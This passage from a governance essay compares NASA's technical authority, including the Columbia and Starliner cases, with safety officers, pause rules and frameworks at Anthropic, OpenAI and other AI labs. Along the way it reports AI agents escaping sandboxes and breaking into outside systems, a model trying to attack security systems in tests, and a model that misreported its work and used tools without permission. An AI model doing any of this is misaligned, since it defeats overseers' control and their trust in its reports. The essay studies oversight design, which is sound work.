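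Some warrant holders had a second job on the project they were judging. *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave* (Cowing, 2006) reproduces a memo to NASA's chief engineer about technical issues raised at a congressional hearing. The memo came from the chief engineer of SOFIA, NASA's airborne telescope, who also held its system warrant. A member of Congress later cited the memo in questioning NASA. The warrant evidently did not stop him from contradicting NASA's leaders, but it's hard to call a project's own chief engineer independent of the project.

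Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, ended the warrants about a year after they began. The centers' engineering departments took over technical authority, which ran through the center directors to the administrator. Program managers had a separate chain of command, and the two chains joined only at the administrator. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety office would certify that the program manager was right.

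Griffin had two main reasons. Some people at the centers had come to believe they owned every requirement, including decisions about what a mission should achieve, which Griffin thought belonged to program managers. NASA was also short of broad technical expertise, and he wanted the departments that did the engineering, rather than scattered individuals, to be responsible for that engineering. *From the Administrator*, a column in ASK Magazine, argued that keeping programs apart from the centers "restores our ability to provide independent technical review". NASA also created a corps of technical fellows, senior experts who would lead their disciplines but hold no technical authority.

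This has some merit, because a department can train successors and has more knowledge than any one person in it. However, the change put the engineers who judge a project back alongside those who do its technical work, and it meant that refusals came from a department instead of a named expert.

NASA has kept the basic separation between technical authority and the authority to run programs, which its current page for the Office of Chief Engineer still describes. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* state that a program's engineering authority is funded separately from the program and that center engineering managers sign that official's performance appraisal. Safety and health officials have their own technical authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*.

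| | Board's recommendation (2003) | Warrant holders (2005) | Center authorities (since 2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the requirements | One independent authority | Individual experts | Engineering and safety departments |
| Who grants waivers | That authority alone | The same experts | The same departments |
| Where the money comes from | Headquarters | A headquarters pool | Outside the program's budget |
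| Whom the holders answer to | Not specified | NASA's chief engineer | Center management, with authority delegated by the chief engineer |
| Who settles a deadlock | Not specified | Headquarters | The administrator |

The shuttle's later record can't show whether any of these arrangements worked. It flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and all the crews came home. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

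The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after three astronauts died in a 1967 fire, is still worried about technical authority and listed it among NASA's biggest challenges in its latest annual report. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that the panel saw it as connected to staff losses, unstable budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. All of these problems were present in the Starliner case.

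### Bringing Starliner home empty

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, companies own their spacecraft and NASA buys rides on them. In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on Starliner's first crewed flight, planned to last eight days. As the capsule approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers and crew got four of the thrusters working again, and the capsule docked.

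NASA and Boeing then had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in the same capsule. After a summer of tests and arguments, NASA brought it back empty in September. The astronauts came home the following March in a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

NASA was right to be cautious. Starliner landed safely, so a crew would have survived this descent, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one axis of control. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes investigators' judgment that losing the remaining thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

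NASA handled dissent better in some ways in 2024 than in 2003. Worried engineers' emails about Columbia never reached the managers in charge of the mission. In 2024 the skeptics were in the meetings, and NASA decided not to bring the crew home on Starliner, even though that embarrassed the program. The memory of Columbia may have influenced this as much as the structure NASA set up afterward. NASA also had another spacecraft to send, so refusing to use Starliner caused delay and expense but did not strand the crew.

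The process was much worse than the outcome. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organization had worked, and NASA released the resulting report in February 2026. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate the data. People yelled in meetings, and one person compared opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill".

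The decision to launch reflects worse on the reforms. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving it. Its technical authorities were in place throughout, so either they agreed to the launch or their objections failed to stop it.

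Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, blamed pressure from within the program. He wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that witnesses routinely described a belief that the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews also influenced discussions of risk. Isaacman had flown to space twice with SpaceX and was judging his predecessors' decisions, so he was not a neutral critic. But the investigators finished their report in November, before he took office, and according to Aerospace America, it also concluded that the wish for two providers at times overrode technical concerns.

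NASA also avoided calling the flight a mishap, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, even though the financial cost was a hundred times the threshold for a "Type A" mishap, the most serious class. The Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. The NASA Office of Inspector General found in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency took 21 months to classify the event, partly because its rules were ambiguous.

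The label affected who was in charge. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said that without one it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. This illustrates why the Columbia board wanted the independent authority to decide what counts as an anomaly. An AI safety officer would need the same right, because otherwise a company could keep the officer out of a decision by describing an alarming test result as routine.

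Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until NASA understands and corrects the causes of the failures. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) puts the next crewed flight in 2028.

### What the copy lacked

NASA's technical authorities had their own funding, but that mainly protected their salaries. The director of Naval Reactors also controls the contracts, the laboratories and the money for tests. During Columbia's flight, nobody in the safety organization could order a test of whether foam would break the wing, and the Board had to run that test itself afterward. With Starliner, NASA bought a service at a fixed price and had only limited rights to Boeing's data. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA did not use its right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, and so never fully analyzed the failures there.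 At an AI company, the equivalent resources would be computing power and full access to the model, and a safety officer who lacks them has to rely on the research team's own tests.

NASA also lacked enough experts. Naval Reactors has its own laboratories, while the warrant holders had to borrow engineers from the centers. According to Isaacman, NASA's hands-off approach to Starliner left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence. The shortage is getting worse. Budget cuts will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

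The warrant system's most obvious weakness was that it existed only as agency policy, while Naval Reactors is protected by statute. Griffin needed no one's permission to abolish the warrants. He may have had good reasons, but an administrator with bad ones could have done the same. In an AI company, that power would usually belong to the chief executive, whose decisions the safety officer is supposed to block.

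## What the power to stop training or release would consist of

NASA's safety office signed off on shuttle flights for years, but its signature was a weak check. An AI company could make its safety officer's veto equally weak, for example by applying it only to public releases, counting the officer's silence as consent, or letting the chief executive hear appeals.

### Which decisions the power covers

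Requiring the officer's approval only at release may come too late. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. One option under discussion is to keep future models inside the company, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An officer who could veto only releases would have no power over a model kept internal, even if it was writing the company's code and helping to build its successor.

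Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean almost any number of employees. But Anthropic has itself disclosed a model that a release veto would not cover. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and in August had no plans to release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's main AI law covers models that a company uses only internally.

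Even approval before internal deployment can come too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An officer who approved only deployments would have had no decision to make about those runs and tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

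The officer's power would therefore have to cover six decisions, and a company could find a way around each of them.

| Decision | What the officer approves | How a company could avoid the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The size of the run, the security around it and the test plan | Split the run into parts that each fall below the threshold |
| Continuing the run | Carrying on after a scheduled test or an alarm | Classify the alarm as routine |
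| Internal deployment | Which staff and AI agents may use the model, and for what | Call the use "testing" |
| Limited release | Access for named customers or testers | Keep adding names |
| General release | Access for the public, or publication of the weights | Present a new model as an update to an approved one |
| Withdrawal | Keeping a model available after new evidence of danger | Publish the weights, which nobody can recall |

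Companies have already held back at several of these points, though by management's own choice. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also planned a limited release of its Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers. The only forced withdrawal happened when the US government cut off access to Fable.

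An approval also has to expire, because models keep changing. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that lapses once the model has improved by more than a set margin, for example through further training with over 10% of the original computing power. If approvals had a similar limit, a company could not use an old one to release a much stronger model.

The officer can't approve every decision that affects safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, and an officer who had to sign all of them would be managing the project. They propose an outside supervisor who could stop three things: training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).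 They warn that a company could set the thresholds so high that the limits never apply. An officer also needs the power to halt a run in progress, because refusing permission would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which left their sandbox without anyone's permission.

### When the officer says nothing

If the officer has only a veto, managers gain by telling the officer late or burying the important result in a long file. If managers need the officer's signature to proceed, they have a reason to give the officer whatever would speed up approval.

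Under positive approval, an officer could block a model indefinitely by not answering, and would never have to give a reason that anyone could challenge. The company will want a deadline, but treating a missed deadline as approval would turn the rule back into a veto. It would be better to require a written answer within, say, ten working days, and to pass the file to a deputy if none comes. The model would stay on hold until one of them answered.

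A review period does very little if the reviewers can't block release. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Nothing in it stops a developer from releasing the model when the review period ends, whatever officials find.

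OpenAI uses a stricter default for alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the right default because work stops when the teams are unsure. But OpenAI does not say which team decides if they disagree, and the research team may well want to continue.

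### Who has to prove what

Missing evidence counts against release if the company has to show that a model is safe, but in favor of release if the officer has to show that it is dangerous. This difference matters more as models become too capable for the tests to measure. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Model 2's greater capability would have made the job harder for an officer who had to prove that it was dangerous.

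In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since called for every AI company to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

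But the burden of proof can become a formality. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. For the most advanced models, a sound case may not be possible at all. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A company under commercial pressure may prefer lowering its standard of proof to pausing.

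The officer also has to make the decision personally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that formal human authorization may not mean a human made the decision. If AI agents run the tests, summarize the results and draft the approval, the officer's signature may add nothing. The paper suggests that companies disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, and every case in which an AI agent made one of those decisions.

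### Waivers and changes to the rules

Under the proposal, only the officer can grant waivers, but each waiver should still specify a model, a reason and an expiry date. Otherwise waivers will accumulate, as they did in the space shuttle program.

Control over waivers would achieve little if managers could change the requirement itself, because they could move a threshold when a model reached it instead of seeking a waiver. When OpenAI announced its August pause, with Astra possibly at the highest risk level in its rules, it was also rewriting those rules. It had respectable reasons, since most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and OpenAI said it wanted stronger evidence of safe behavior throughout training. Even so, the officer would have to agree to every change to the rules, and a looser rule should not apply to a model already under review.

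Some exceptions are software settings. Companies use automated filters to block high-risk actions by AI agents, but users can change what the filters block and which exceptions they allow, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. An officer who controlled the written policy but not these settings could refuse an exception that an engineer had already switched on.

### How long a hold lasts and who can end it

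Anthropic has adopted a fixed hold. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the essay announcing the hold, but he thinks it is enough to keep a new model from immediately improving the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). A fixed hold is easy for outsiders to understand and for managers to plan around, but this one ends after 14 days regardless of what the researchers have found.

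A hold can instead last until the company meets a condition. OpenAI kept a large reinforcement learning run on hold until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI itself set those requirements and decided that it had met them. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports this pause followed a series of safety incidents, including one in which an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access. The August requirements may therefore not have been enough. Someone other than the people who want to resume should judge whether the company has met the condition.

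Many more people can have the power to start a hold than the power to keep one going. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. That person might have an hour to justify the halt to the risk and compliance teams, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. One designated employee would carry out the halts, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it tried to manipulate them. The technical team would have to convince the board that training was safe before it resumed. This last rule is essential because if a hold lapsed unless someone senior renewed it, managers could end it simply by waiting.

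Officers make mistakes, so somebody has to hear appeals. If the chief executive hears them, the officer is only an adviser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's rules, under which executive officers make the final decision on deployment and also judge whether the recommendation they received was a good-faith effort. Rosenbacke and colleagues would send a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The company would have to disclose who can override a stop and report every override to a designated body. The stop would have to stay in force during the appeal, because a released model may do harm before anyone rules. Whoever decides the appeal would also need their own engineers, or they would tend to defer to the side with more engineers, usually management.

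Employees also need a way to appeal against an approval, since a company might appoint an officer who never refuses anything. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the technical objection. Someone else can present the objection if the employee wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal against the panel's decision.

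The power to stop training or release can also weaken if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this example and want companies to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody has. An AI company would test it by halting a real training run and measuring how long that takes.

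### A disputed hold in numbers

Suppose an officer wants to hold a finished model for 30 days to fix a weakness. In this invented example, each day of delay costs the company $20 million, or $600 million in all, and the hold would cut the chance that the model causes $100 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society on average. If the company's loss is also society's only cost, society gains by waiting.

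The company, however, would not pay for all the harm. If it bore only a tenth, the hold would be worth $100 million to the company and cost it $600 million. Managers acting in the company's interest would release the model, while an officer charged with public safety would refuse, even if they agreed on every fact. More safety research might not change the managers' decision, because even a hold that removed the risk entirely would be worth only $200 million to the company.

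Let p be the cut in the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, C the cost of the hold and s the company's share of the harm. Society gains from the hold if p × H > C, but the company gains only if s × p × H > C. Here, society would gain and the company would lose if the hold cut the risk by between 0.6 and 6 percentage points.

Now change only how much the hold achieves.

| Effect of the $600 million hold on the risk | Worth to society | Worth to the company | Officer's decision | Management's decision |
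|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 0% | $2 billion | $200 million | Hold | Release |
| From 2% to 1% | $1 billion | $100 million | Hold | Release |
| From 2% to 1.4% | $600 million | $60 million | Either | Release |
| From 2% to 1.5% | $500 million | $50 million | Release | Release |

In the last row, the officer should allow the release. A 1.5% chance of a $100 billion disaster is still alarming, but a 30-day hold would not reduce it enough to justify the cost of the delay. If the remaining risk outweighed the model's entire value, the officer should refuse to release the model rather than delay it.

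The officer in this table weighs the costs of a hold against the risk it removes. An officer whose charter mentioned only safety would refuse in every row, since every hold reduces the risk. A fixed limit on risk could also lead to a refusal in every row. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets an illustrative limit of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A model with a 1% yearly chance of such an event would be at 100,000 times that limit. A company that wants its officer to weigh costs has to write that into the charter, and a company that prefers a fixed limit has to accept that some models may never pass.

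The example's biggest simplification is that everybody knows the probabilities. In reality, nobody can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk with any confidence. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given very hard hacking tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. There is no accepted way to convert that difference into the probability of a $100 billion disaster.

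Managers could therefore claim that the hold would cut the risk by only 0.3 points. It would then be worth $300 million to society, and releasing the model would look better for the public. Whoever hears the appeal should get both sides' estimates in writing before anyone mentions the cost of the delay. If the estimates differ, the dispute is at least partly technical, and experts can examine the evidence. If they match, the two sides disagree only about how much weight to give harm to outsiders, and the company's managers should not decide that.

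## Safety officers and advisory groups inside company management

At frontier AI companies, managers currently decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable. The safety roles meant to check them are based on documents that the companies wrote and can change.

### What Anthropic's officer approves

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer also reviews major contracts, checks that the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and decides how to interpret the policy.

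The power to interpret the policy may be the most valuable of these, because many of its terms are vague and whoever interprets them decides when a rule applies. The tests have become vaguer too. When Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

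On paper, then, the officer has several elements of independent technical authority. But the policy doesn't define a "relevant" decision or list the decisions that need the officer's approval. It also has fewer fixed requirements than it used to. Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made that kind of promise only for certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In other cases, it has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks.

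This makes it harder for the officer to refuse. An engineer at Naval Reactors can point to a requirement that a component fails to meet. An Anthropic officer who refused would often have to defend a personal judgment about benefits and drawbacks to a chief executive who disagreed.

The timing of Anthropic's main formal decision is also a problem. It concerns the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. If Anthropic starts using a dangerous new model internally between reports, it reviews in the next report whether doing so was reasonable. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks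 than earlier ones.

The officer may well approve such a model before anyone uses it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on review before internal deployment. But the policy doesn't require that review before deployment, so the company could drop it without changing the policy. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, no reactor starts up without the director's approval.

### If the officer and the chief executive disagree

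The policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the officer but has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The report goes to both for "final review and approval", which suggests that both have to approve and that the officer can block a model by refusing. But the chief executive can presumably replace the officer, and so might prevail in practice. The policy also does not specify whether a model stays on hold during the dispute or who would hear an appeal.

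If the chief executive or the officer refused to approve a Risk Report, the board might not learn of the dispute. The policy requires them to tell the board and the Trust about a report once they have both approved it, but it has no such rule for a report that one of them refused to approve. Some dissent would still reach the board and the Trust, because they also receive the staff's criticisms of each approved report, and at least 200 employees see the full text. If the officer objected in private and then gave way, there would be less record of the disagreement.

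Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

In one case, the chief executive and the officer cannot decide alone. Anthropic sometimes justifies a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. If that argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a sensible safeguard, because a company could use the argument to excuse almost any release. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a major role.

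### Who holds the post

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan is the most recent publicly known holder of the position. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, and it doesn't bar the officer from having another job at the company.

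Kaplan's two jobs conflict because the chief science officer has a stake in the research succeeding and the safety officer may have to stop it. For the same reason, SUBSAFE would not let a program manager approve waivers. On the other hand, Kaplan understands the models as well as almost anyone, whereas NASA's safety staff lacked expertise before the Columbia accident.

Kaplan is also probably harder to push aside than an outsider would be, because he is a founder, like the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders together keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A hired successor would not have this protection.

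Anthropic has some safeguards against a bad safety officer. Employees can report violations of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct must reach a board member. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but it does not assess whether the company's decisions were right.

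### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not share in the final decision, but it has some technical authority. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI ability could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. In doubtful cases, it makes the final ruling on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. It can also demand deeper testing, such as having human experts try to misuse the model.

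The group then judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend better ones or a more limited deployment. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker, the decision in practice falls to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated substitute. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release.

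Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for a committee that wants managers to listen, but it would be strange for a body with the power to refuse a release, because refusal is about as disruptive as a recommendation can be.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI may take competitors into account. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledges this publicly, shows that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit what OpenAI may do, whereas Anthropic's rule changes who has to approve the decision. How strict OpenAI's conditions are in practice depends on the people who decide whether they have been met.

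The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was then publishing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under that document, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", which leaves the company considerable freedom over when to do it.

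OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, who leads and carries out the technical strategy behind the framework. When the company advertised the job in December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described it as anticipating harms and guiding how the company reduces them. The head therefore influences release decisions by shaping the evidence that the advisory group sees, but the framework leaves the decisions themselves to others.

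It is unclear how much of a team the job still has. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, management can reorganize the team without asking anyone outside the company, whereas abolishing Naval Reactors would take an act of Congress.

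### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has something close to a positive approval rule. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. An update that September extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. The framework names three councils as possible reviewers, including the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. The framework doesn't specify which council makes the final decision. The rule guarantees that someone reviews the safety case, but because senior managers lead the councils, the reviewer may be part of line management.

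Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, staff recommend whether to deploy a model, and the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates decide. Meta's framework from the same month lets a leadership team approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta commits to stop developing a model if it could make a catastrophe possible and the company can't reduce the risk enough. The leadership team can therefore stop a model, but it is not independent of the people who want to release it.

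xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers. They are responsible for reducing those risks, but the framework gives them no right to refuse a release. This is personal accountability without decision rights, an uncomfortable position for the risk owners if something goes wrong.

### A review board that Microsoft bypassed

The clearest known failure involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review and approve major models before their public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to prevent a wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but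 later confirmed that some had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The board formally had the stronger kind of authority, since nothing was supposed to proceed until it approved. But Microsoft already had the model and could run the tests without the board's help. Naval Reactors avoids this problem by stationing its own inspectors in the shipyards. An AI company could go further and build the approval requirement into its software, so that nobody can serve a new model to users until the safety officer unlocks it. If a partner company also had the model, the lock would have to cover the partner's computers too.

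### A release that OpenAI canceled

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

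This is good evidence that safety staff without a veto can influence a major release. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help, so canceling it presumably cost OpenAI something. But its faults also made it a worse product, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. Safety and commercial interests were therefore partly aligned, and the case for an independent authority rests on situations where they conflict. Zeff's account also doesn't identify who made the decision, so it is unclear whether Altman needed persuading.

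### OpenAI's August pause

The Preparedness Framework contains one rule that looks automatic. If a model reaches Critical capability in hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule may have applied to Astra, which was still in development when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 7 that the model might have reached this level.

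Eleven days later, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause may therefore have had more to do with the escape than with the rule.

The rule applies when a model has reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule this out, so somebody has to decide whether the rule covers that case. A cautious officer would apply it, since the tests may never give a clear answer, while managers with a launch date could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply.

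In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the update was still unfinished when the question arose with Astra. Such delays tend to happen when nobody is responsible for finishing a requirement before a project needs it.

### How Anthropic has changed its rules and its plans

Anthropic has also changed its requirements at awkward moments. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the exclusion would not change the risk much because few employees could carry out such a theft. But if a looser requirement could not apply to a model already under review, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay Claude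 Opus 4.

In an earlier, more minor case, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. An independent officer might have made the same change, but would not have been relaxing a deadline they had to meet themselves.

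Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 are more encouraging. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation. If a year's progress had previously been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled pace would mean two such increases in one year, or 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own.

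In July, Anthropic had loosened the definition of this threshold so that a steady pace of progress would not count, no matter how much of the progress came from AI. It still declared the threshold met in a document for prospective shareholders. This suggests that commercial interests do not always sway the company's judgments.

Meeting the threshold calls for measures such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats, but it does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic also recommends that all developers at this level have controls strong enough to keep even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal model use, but it does not promise to follow this industry-wide advice on its own.

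On November 30 Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training. Landymore reports that the start moved from November to January. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any particular incident. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

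These are substantial steps that a company concerned only with revenue would not have taken, but they depend on the chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's voluntary actions first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, the chief executive can presumably end these holds as well as start them. Deutscher reports that Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or tries to deploy one internally. That would be stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which requires its main assessment on a calendar schedule.

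In every 2026 case, the company's leaders either wanted to hold back or agreed to. None of the accounts describes a safety officer stopping a model that the chief executive wanted to ship, or a chief executive overruling an officer who tried. Officers may settle such disagreements early and privately, or they may rarely start one they expect to lose.

### The roles compared with the director of Naval Reactors

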